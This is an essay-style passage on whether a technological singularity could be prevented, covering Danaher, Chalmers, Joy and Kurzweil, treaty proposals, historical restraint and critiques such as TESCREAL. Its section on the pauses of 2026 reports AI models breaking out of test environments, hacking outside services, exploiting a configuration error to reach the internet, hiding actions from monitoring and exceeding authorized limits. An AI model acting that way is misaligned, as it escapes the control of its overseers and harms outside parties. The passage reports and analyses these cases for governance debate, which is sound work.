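Only a legitimate decision could answer Häggström's objection about consent. Even if a company proved that its machine was perfectly safe and would benefit everyone, it would still have made the choice for them. A legitimate decision could also permit some risk, just as a patient can agree to dangerous surgery. Safety research would still matter, because people cannot give informed consent without a fair idea of the danger.

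*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. It takes up a public statement's call for a ban until there is both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Researchers could reach that consensus and the public could still refuse. The treaty's supporters would then have to decide whether they had wanted public support for its own sake or had expected it to follow once the machines were safe.

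## Whether the singularity could be prevented

Beyond feasibility and desirability, a third question is whether people could stop or long delay a singularity that is technically possible. A public that rejects superintelligence can avoid it only if its refusal stops people from building it. Similarly, a desirability critique gives people a reason to stop the singularity only if they are able to stop it. If they aren't, it gives them at most a reason to prepare. For example, almost everyone would call it bad that the sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, but nobody campaigns against it because nobody can prevent it.

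Critiques differ in how much people must be able to prevent. Someone who objects only to uncontrollable machines will be satisfied if people can avoid building those. McKibben fears that superintelligence would empty human life of meaning, so for him people must be able to avoid every kind of superintelligence.

### Danaher's three theses

Danaher gave preventability a place of its own in his framework of 2012, which has three theses.

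1. The Explosion Thesis: there will be an intelligence explosion.
2. The Unfriendliness Thesis: any AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours, or to act against ours.
3. The Inevitability Thesis: the creation of an unfriendly AI+ is inevitable.

Each thesis is one point on a scale. Someone who rejects the Unfriendliness Thesis, for example, may think friendly machines highly likely, or may spread her confidence over the range in between. At the far end of the third scale is "evitability", a word Danaher took from Daniel Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, which simply means that people can avoid the event. He described two positions at each end of this scale:

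- Strong inevitability: someone will create an unfriendly AI+, and it will be able to achieve its goals.
- Containment: someone will create an unfriendly AI+, but it need not be able to achieve its goals.
- AI-husbandry: people can avoid creating an unfriendly AI+ and create a friendly one instead.
- Strong evitability: people can avoid creating any AI+, friendly or unfriendly.

Only strong inevitability implies that people can do nothing useful. Someone who believes in containment expects the hostile machine to arrive but still has a reason to prepare a secure way to confine it.

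According to Danaher, anyone who accepts the Explosion Thesis (or just expects AI+), the Unfriendliness Thesis and strong inevitability should expect an "AI-pocalypse", in which machines take over and do something very bad. Someone who accepts AI-husbandry instead of strong inevitability has grounds for cautious optimism, which Danaher suspected was the usual attitude among researchers. Those he called "AI-topians" expect AI+ to be friendly and want as much of it as possible, as soon as possible.

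Cautious optimism holds that any AI+ is highly likely to be unfriendly, but that people can make a friendly one. These beliefs are consistent only if "highly likely" describes what happens when nobody takes special precautions. Danaher also did not name the position McKibben needs, which is that AI+ is feasible and would be bad, but people can decline to build it.

He was most pessimistic about the third thesis. He argued that if a technology is feasible and would bring some strategic advantage, and people have incentives to create it, someone probably will. He thought AI+ met all three conditions and wasn't sure there was any good way to avoid it, though he was open to suggestions. This argument supports the claim that AI+ is probable, but not that it is inevitable. It also concerns AI+ in general, so a conclusion about unfriendly AI+ also requires the Unfriendliness Thesis.

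### How a judgment can defeat a forecast

Chalmers divided the defeaters that his forecast excludes into situational and motivational defeaters. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a world war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, when people could create AI but don't want to, and active prevention, when some people stop others by legal, financial or military means. He thought these two categories covered all defeaters, because someone who can do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it.

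A defeater could arise before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. In the later stages, the machines' motives matter too. Engineers might design AI+ to have no wish for successors, or the machines might realize that creating more intelligent ones was against their interests. An advocate of the singularity could reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would be enough. Chalmers accepted that this might well be correct if such a machine came first, but if other AI+ already existed, they might hold it in check.

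He considered defeaters, rather than diminishing returns, the most serious obstacle to a singularity, and thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. Desirability critiques can therefore affect whether a singularity happens. If enough people become convinced that it would be terrible, and act on that belief, it won't happen, even if every technical premise behind the forecasts was right.

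*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) counts deliberate slowing, including for ethical reasons, among the things that could keep human-level AI from arriving. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence by some date if nobody intervenes, and a 25 per cent chance that governments will agree on an effective ban before then. Her forecast should be 45 per cent. A persuasive book about the dangers might raise the chance of a ban to 50 per cent, which would lower her forecast to 30 per cent even if she learned nothing new about computers.

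Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". For example, a legislator who believes that nobody can stop superintelligence has little reason to vote for a law that might stop it.

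However, a widely shared judgment is not enough by itself. Disinclination works only if everyone able to build the machine shares it, because a single willing laboratory could build it even if all the others refused. Active prevention can work without unanimity, but only if its supporters have enough power to overrule those who disagree.

### Joy and Kurzweil on relinquishment

The best-known dispute about prevention began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics.

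1. These technologies can produce things that copy themselves, such as germs, tiny machines or intelligent robots, so one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm.
2. Unlike nuclear weapons, they require knowledge more than rare materials and large factories, so many people will be able to use them.
3. People can't escape by settling other planets, because most of them would stay behind and the danger might follow the rest.
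4. Defences would be too late or too dangerous. An artificial immune system that hunted rogue tiny machines, for example, might attack living things instead.
5. The only realistic alternative left is relinquishment, which means not developing the technologies that are too dangerous and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by international treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He acknowledged that his proposal would be harder to carry out, because governments had developed the old weapons in national laboratories, whereas companies all over the world were developing the new technologies for profit. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

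The precedent is also less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to make them.

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed with Joy about feasibility and often defended Joy's predictions against sceptics. He did not dismiss the dangers either, but he objected to Joy's proposed solution for four reasons.

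First, giving up whole fields would deprive people with cancer and other diseases of treatments that the same research might produce. This may be true, but it concerns whether people should give up a technology, not whether they could.

Second, he wrote that relinquishment would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". That is a good reason to expect that nobody will stop alone, but a weaker reason to think that everyone couldn't stop together. If everyone stopped, no one would fall behind a rival, though everyone would give up the wealth the technology might have brought.

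Third, technologies are entangled. Nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller components in thousands of projects with different aims, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project. Fourth, a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

The last two reasons conflict. If advanced technology depends on a whole rich industrial society, as Kurzweil argued, then a secret group cut off from that society should find it very hard to keep developing it. Kurzweil could answer that the group would steal or buy what it needed, but it would surely progress more slowly than an open industry.

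Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists not make machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would force self-copying machines to fetch the instructions for copying from a secure central computer. He concluded that he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a ban should be. Max More was less conciliatory, calling Joy's thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

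Granularity is useful because a ban on superintelligence need not be a ban on AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates developments that governments should prohibit, above all a runaway to superintelligence, from those they should manage. It also suggests forbidding systems that copy themselves, escape their enclosures or improve themselves without supervision. Such a ban would leave people free to use AI to look for cancer drugs, which answers much of Kurzweil's first objection. But inspectors would need a clear line to enforce, and drawing one would be difficult because the same general abilities that make an AI system good at medical research may also make it good at AI research.

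### Would someone always build it?

The claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence usually rests on four premises.

1. Competition: whoever builds it first will gain a large advantage, so no one will stop while rivals continue.
2. Many actors: too many companies and states could build it for all of them to refrain.
3. Secrecy: those who promise to stop could continue without anyone finding out.
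4. Falling cost: even if today's developers all stop, the work will become so cheap that somebody else can do it.

Chalmers came across the first premise when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+ despite its risks, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

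This reasoning depends on the winner being able to control what it built. If the control argument is right, an American superintelligence could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Suppose a government values building superintelligence first at 100, a rival building it first at −100, nobody building it at 0, and anyone losing control of it at −1,000. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 20 per cent whether one side builds it or both do, and that if both try, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value to the government.

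| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Government stops | 0 | −280 |
| Government builds | −120 | −200 |

The government does best by doing whatever its rival does. If both sides reason this way, it is stable for both to stop or for both to build, though both would prefer to stop. With these made-up values, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did if the chance of losing control were below about 9 per cent. So competition makes a race inevitable only when the competitors think the danger is small. When they think it is large, each could stop if it were confident that the other would, so believing that a race is inevitable helps to cause one.

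History gives some support to this more hopeful reading. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned promising technologies. States have undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust" over an enemy. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. These weapons promised a strategic advantage, so the cases count against the claim that states always build whatever would give them one.

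They count less against the second premise. Most states that considered nuclear weapons never acquired them, but the weapons exist because a few states built them. If five developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of refraining from superintelligence, the chance that all five refrain is 77 per cent. With twenty developers it falls to 36 per cent. Real decisions aren't independent, and a treaty could make each developer's restraint more likely by assuring it of the others', but these figures show why frequent restraint doesn't amount to prevention. The radiological weapons are a better precedent, as all three powers gave them up, though having nuclear explosives to rely on instead must have helped.

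*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts the second premise and concludes that enforcement must be global, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A ban in one country would mostly move the work to another. The nearest precedent for such enforcement, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed it to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have given an international body control of the materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws a lesson from this failure, citing the argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. But it also notes that the shock of a new technology can briefly widen what is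 politically possible. The Baruch Plan is an example, since governments at least discussed giving up national control of nuclear weapons.

The argument that work could continue in secret is currently weaker for AI than for biology. A few people can grow a germ in an ordinary laboratory, but training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre full of specialized chips, which inspectors could monitor.

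The fourth premise threatens this arrangement. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and fewer than two in ten, even without better chips. Monitoring data centres would then be useless, because ordinary computers could do the work. *An International Agreement* warns that progress is sometimes much faster than this, and that AI able to automate its own development could find efficient algorithms quickly enough to offset limits on hardware.

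But a ban could slow the trend, which comes from a rich industry where thousands of people test ideas on large numbers of chips. If governments outlawed the research as well as the training, far fewer people would look for better algorithms, and those who did would have a harder time testing them. The cost would probably still fall, but more slowly. However, governments would have to police ideas, and Joy, who wanted to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge, admitted that this would meet strong resistance.

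The four premises together show that permanent prevention would be very hard, though none shows that superintelligence is inevitable. Maas's cases do little to change this conclusion. He identifies several factors that made restraint easier in the past, including a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. These factors are weaker or absent for AI. Companies already earn a great deal from models far short of superintelligence, so each step funds the next. Maas thinks the historical record should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but not highly optimistic.

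In an online discussion, Maas put his full list at about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint and said that many needed much further analysis. It is often hard to tell whether people gave up a technology because they judged it dangerous or because it was expensive and didn't work. Maas points out that the record may understate restraint, since historians rarely notice machines that nobody built. But because those machines were never built, it is also easy to credit restraint with stopping one that would have failed anyway.

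### Pausing, delaying and preventing

Several of Maas's cases are delays. The flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, after people had been weaving without it for about five thousand years. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", but others kept developing them.

In a pause, one or more developers stop some of their work, intending to resume it later. This delays the singularity only if they would have been among those to bring it about and don't make up the lost time. Prevention requires that nobody ever brings it about, or at least that it happens so late that the difference hardly matters to anyone now alive.

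Scientists have shown that they can pause research voluntarily. After biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, they observed a moratorium on certain experiments because of the possible dangers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts that the Asilomar conference offered safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue. The moratorium was therefore a success by the standard of a conditional critic, who wants scientists to wait until the work is safe, though someone who thought that people should never alter genes would have considered it a failure.

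### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run of such training stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones went ahead.

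In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

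The two pauses refute the claim that a company in a fierce race will never stop voluntarily. OpenAI stopped twice in three months, and reported that its new security standards had brought great cost and delay to its research. But it stopped to continue more safely. OpenAI had committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it could not make safe enough. This is a conditional critic's policy, with the company itself judging whether the condition is met. The effect on the date of the singularity must also have been tiny. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic's figures suggest, a complete halt of 11 days would leave a company only about 6 per cent behind where it would have been.

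The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a company can fail to see what its own AI systems are doing, foreign inspectors could miss it too, even with the company's full cooperation.

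Anthropic also halted some work that summer, writing on 31 August that it had stopped external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Shelving a release protects the public from that model, but it is a weaker form of restraint than pausing training because the company has already built the model and can develop the next one just as easily.

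By then the heads of the companies were asking for a slower race. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind its rivals, but it can't coordinate the industry's pace alone. This fits the table above, in which each side would rather stop, but only if the other does.

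Governments could provide that assurance, but the American government declined to. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditing how carefully a company works also doesn't limit its pace of development.

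Four days earlier, as Axios reported, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Such talks could matter more than any company's pause, because the two governments have the greatest need to know whether the other would stop. So far, neither has offered to slow down.

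## What each kind of critique implies about the other

A person can consistently hold any combination of views on whether the singularity is feasible and whether it is desirable, but people often argue from one view to the other. Such arguments usually need an extra premise, which may be false.

### "It will not happen, so its dangers need no attention"

This inference is valid for anyone who is certain. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, nobody will ever suffer at the hands of one. But most feasibility critiques only make the singularity less likely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 20 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe if it comes. The chance of a catastrophe is then

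0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1 per cent. If the catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people now alive, that would be equivalent to 82 million expected deaths. A critic who halves the first figure still leaves a 0.5 per cent chance, or 41 million expected deaths. To bring the danger down to one in a million, she would have to cut the first figure ten-thousandfold, to 0.0005 per cent.

She would also have to be extremely sure of her reasoning. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that she has a sound argument that superintelligence is impossible. If the argument is unsound, she is back at 5 per cent. The danger is then 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000, and she would need to be 99.99 per cent confident to reduce it to one in a million. Hardly any argument about the future of technology deserves that much confidence, and Thorstad does not claim anything close to that for his case against rapid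 growth.

Evidence about today's technology is even less likely to remove the worry about a singularity. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary described AI as arguably just one more step in a decades-long trend towards using more mathematics and data, and said that the scientists behind famous "AI discoveries" had done the ingenious part themselves. In 2023 this was a fair reason to lower the estimated probability of a singularity, but it is a weaker reason now that Claude agents have designed their own experiments.

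Some feasibility critiques instead change the second figure, the chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic. If superintelligence comes without an intelligence explosion, people will have more time to notice and correct their mistakes. If that cut the figure from 20 per cent to 5, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.25 per cent, even though superintelligence was as likely as before. A critique could also raise the figure. If superintelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, it might arrive with little warning.

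A better reply to the calculation is that a 1 per cent danger is not worth spending money on if the money would achieve nothing, or would achieve more elsewhere. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people. To do as well with the same money, safety research would have to lower the 20 per cent figure by about 0.05 percentage points. If a critic shows that superintelligence is half as likely, the research would have to lower that figure by twice as much. Feasibility critiques can therefore change how people should spend their money, even when they are far too weak to make the danger negligible. However, nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would lower the risk.

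Another reply is that superintelligence needs no special attention because work on more familiar problems would deal with it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens human existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance and malice, which we already have good reasons to guard against. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that every route to disaster involves a failing. Many researchers could each act reasonably and together produce something dangerous. A defender could call this a collective failing, but if every disaster counts as a failing by definition, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

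### Small probabilities and huge stakes

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous stake. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that preventing a hostile superintelligence was the most important thing anyone could do, however unlikely one was, because so many people might live in the future. She found this ridiculous. The philosopher Émile Torres, speaking with her, cited an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe. If that is right, a one in 10^40 chance of saving them is worth 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today.

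The stake overwhelms everything else in such a calculation. The answer depends on whether the probability is one in 10^40 or one in 10^60, and nobody can tell which. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, because anyone could use it to get your money by promising a large enough reward.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that hardly anyone worries about AI for this reason. People who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and philosophers who discuss Pascal's mugging mostly treat it as a paradox to solve. Brennan admits that people who take strange arguments seriously find it hard to give a principled stopping point.

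The distrust seems justified for a probability of one in 10^40, but it does not carry over to 1 per cent. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, and the 82 million deaths in the example above include only people already alive. A critic can still object that the 5 and 20 per cent were guesses, which is a good reason to treat the result as rough, but better estimates could be higher or lower.

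Distrust of tiny probabilities also makes feasibility critiques more useful. Showing that superintelligence is almost impossible can reassure someone who ignores sufficiently small chances, but not someone who multiplies every chance by 10^58 lives.

### "It would be terrible, so nobody will build it"

Showing that the singularity would be terrible doesn't show that it won't happen, unless we add a premise about what people will do. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a version of this inference in 2018 when he wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one". This is reasonable advice, but as a prediction it assumes that everyone able to build the machine will recognize the danger and either choose not to build it or be prevented from doing so.

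Swoboda and colleagues discuss Pinker's remark as part of what they call the checkpoints argument, that people will have several chances to intervene because they can decline to build a superintelligence, refuse to let it run the economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it misbehaves. Some critics add that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its power and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen.

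Swoboda and colleagues think that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates the machine. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. Its need for human suppliers would protect people only until machines could supply it. The first checkpoint is more promising, but developers would have to know when they were about to build something dangerous, and new abilities have often surprised them. They would also have to cooperate, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 make that evidence somewhat less bleak, but Pinker's advice requires developers to stop permanently.

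Fear of superintelligence can prevent it only if people act on that fear. If everyone relaxes because they think the danger makes a ban likely, a ban becomes less likely.

### Hope and the charge of religion

The opposite mistake is to believe that the singularity will happen because it would be wonderful. Critics often accuse its proponents of this by comparing their belief to a religion. The two share a coming event that ends ordinary history, a being of immense power, eternal life for those who reach the new age, and ruin if things go wrong. Torres describes a "secular religion" in which people build heaven for themselves, and thinks atheists invented it to replace the meaning and hope that traditional religion offered. Gebru wonders whether eminent scientists convert to it because they want to feel important.

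Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. This answers the suggestion that the hope is unhealthy but leaves open whether it is realistic.

A more direct reply is that people's motives for believing something do not settle whether it is true. Someone who longs for a cure for her illness may be right that researchers will find one. Similarly, the strength of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on who presents it.

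Motives matter more when we rely on someone's word. If an expert would predict the singularity with equal confidence whether or not it was coming, because he cannot bear to die, his prediction is no evidence for it, however much he knows. We would have more reason to suspect this motive if he replaced each failed forecast with a new one that still fell within his lifetime. A change of mind toward an unwelcome conclusion would count against the suspicion. Yudkowsky, for example, first hoped for the singularity and later came to fear that it would kill everyone, which he would not have concluded if he had simply believed what he liked. But religions have also predicted the end of the world, so fear doesn't prove that a belief is free of religious feeling.

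Critics also make mistakes about where the belief came from. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang traced worries about AI to Silicon Valley. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory elsewhere, and that Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. The correction is worth making, but the worries could be sound even if they had all started in Silicon Valley.

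Sceptics also have motives. They may reject the idea of superintelligence because they like to think that humans are special, or because the prospect frightens them. If pointing out people's motives were enough to refute their beliefs, it would refute the sceptics' beliefs too.

### "The attempt does harm even if it fails"

Even if the singularity is impossible, people can object to attempts to bring it about, because a failed attempt can still do harm. For example, an alchemist who boils mercury to make gold can poison his neighbours without making any gold.

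Gebru and Torres make an argument of this kind in a 2024 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. In the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they complain that researchers are working on AGI without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper's case against trying to build AGI has roughly these steps.

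1. Engineers can properly test a system for safety only if they know what it is for.
2. The makers of AGI want a system for every purpose, so it has no defined use.
3. So nobody can test it properly, and the pursuit of AGI produces unsafe systems along the way.
4. The pursuit also consumes a great deal of energy, data and labour, and the harm falls mostly on people who already have little power.
5. Talk about utopia and extinction helps companies to avoid responsibility for this harm.

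None of these steps requires AGI to be possible. A critic can therefore consistently argue that superintelligence is a fantasy and that pursuing it is wrong, provided the harms she cites come from real systems. Those harms cannot include human extinction caused by a superintelligence.

Gebru gives the example of workers in Kenya who filtered disturbing material for ChatGPT. One said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. The harm is real, but the goal of AGI may not have caused it, since social media companies employ people to do similar work without trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres have a better case where generality itself causes the problem. For example, a model meant to serve every purpose needs so much training data that its builders may not know what is in it.

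The first three steps are plausible but too strong. Nobody can test a general system for every use, but a hospital can test it for reading X-rays and decline to use it for anything else. The harder problem is a system that goes beyond the use its owners intended, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face. Gebru and Torres could cite that incident as an example of an unsafe, unscoped system, and people who fear superintelligence could cite it as an early warning.

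The argument against the attempt also reverses one of the usual effects of doubt. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, v the value of success with its dangers taken into account, and a the harm done along the way, minus any useful by-products. The value of the attempt is

V = p·v − a

If the value of success (v) is 1,000 and the net harm done by the attempt itself (a) is 10, the attempt is worthwhile only when the probability of success (p) is above 1 per cent. An optimist who learns that p is half of 1 per cent should want to stop, because success is too unlikely to justify the certain harm. If v is negative, a lower p makes the attempt less dangerous, but no value of p makes it worthwhile while a is above zero. However, a is negative if the by-products are good enough. AI that writes software and helps to discover drugs might justify the attempt even if superintelligence never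 comes.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

Gebru and Torres also argue that people pursue AGI despite the harm because of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The first is transhumanism. Extropianism and modern cosmism add to it the goals of settling space and creating new kinds of minds. Singularitarianism expects superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here means a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruism uses evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future.

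According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute DAIR, the values behind much of the drive for AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres point out that eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and that some leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work they consider racist. They find the same attitudes in the longtermist movement's preoccupation with IQ.

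Brennan accepts that the people grouped under the label share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. The similarity is clear from a distance, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

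This seems right, and the history also proves less than Gebru and Torres want. A shared ancestry with eugenics is a reason to look for eugenic prejudices among people building AGI, and finding them would matter a good deal for who gets to choose a machine's values. But the shared ancestry does not show that AGI is impossible or that pursuing it does harm. The five steps above would still hold if the history were wrong. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) likewise argue, without relying on eugenics, that the widespread emphasis on AGI is bad for research.

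Brennan also attacks Torres's wish to slow or halt technological innovation, pointing out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96 per cent do. This is a strong argument against a general halt, but a weak one against the paper, which calls on engineers to build systems with well-defined uses.

### The distraction argument

In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said focusing on it distracts from what matters now. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this popular complaint as an argument with two premises.

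1. Talk of existential risk (which they take to mean the risk of human extinction) increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. Politicians also still address present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic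 risk.

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They cite a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as worries about extinction spread. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

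The evidence is suggestive, but steady interest in present harms does not rule out distraction, since that interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Stronger evidence would be funders moving grants from one problem to the other, or legislators dropping a clause on discrimination to make room for one on superintelligence. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, though that is no reason to dismiss the paper.

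Even if talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, it is a distraction only if it gets more attention than it deserves. A fire alarm takes people's attention away from their work, but that is bad only if there is no fire. Mitchell's complaint therefore relies on her judgment that the danger is very unlikely. Someone who accepts the 1 per cent figure can agree that the two causes compete for attention and still think that extinction deserves a large share. A feasibility critique may support the distraction argument, but the distraction argument cannot itself show that the danger is unlikely.

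### Doubt as a political tool

People can also voice doubts about superintelligence to get something they want. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announced a 2018 paper on this possibility, "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool", in *October Newsletter*. He calls scepticism politicized when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main precedent is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s encouraged the idea that the science on cancer was too unsettled to justify regulating cigarettes.

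Baum found no campaign of that kind against worries about superintelligence, only hints of milder forms. AI researchers had reason to play down grand predictions because earlier failures had cost them funding. The British Science Research Council, for example, cut its support for AI after a critical report in 1973. Some technology executives had also dismissed the danger, though Baum offered no proof that they did so to avoid regulation. Of 45 AGI projects in a survey he cited, only two dismissed the risks.

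He thought a campaign could work unusually well if one began, because the people who understand the technology best often build it for a living, and nobody can run an experiment to settle whether a machine that does not exist would be dangerous. In a companion paper, he recommended stopping misinformation before it spreads because it is hard to correct afterwards. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

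The best evidence of politicized doubt would be a difference between what a company believes and what it says. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it. An AI company would be doing something similar if it planned internally for superintelligence within five years while its lobbyists told legislators that it was science fiction. Secret payments to sceptical academics would also be evidence, as would doubts that appeared only when a bill was pending. An executive's scepticism is not enough evidence by itself. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. Meta stood to gain if legislators agreed, but he may have been sincere.

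### Danger as marketing

The opposite accusation is that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, since a machine powerful enough to end the world also seems valuable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as marketing. It cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Gebru and Torres add that warnings let companies present themselves as guardians of humanity, and Baum compares such companies to polluters who advertise their concern for the environment.

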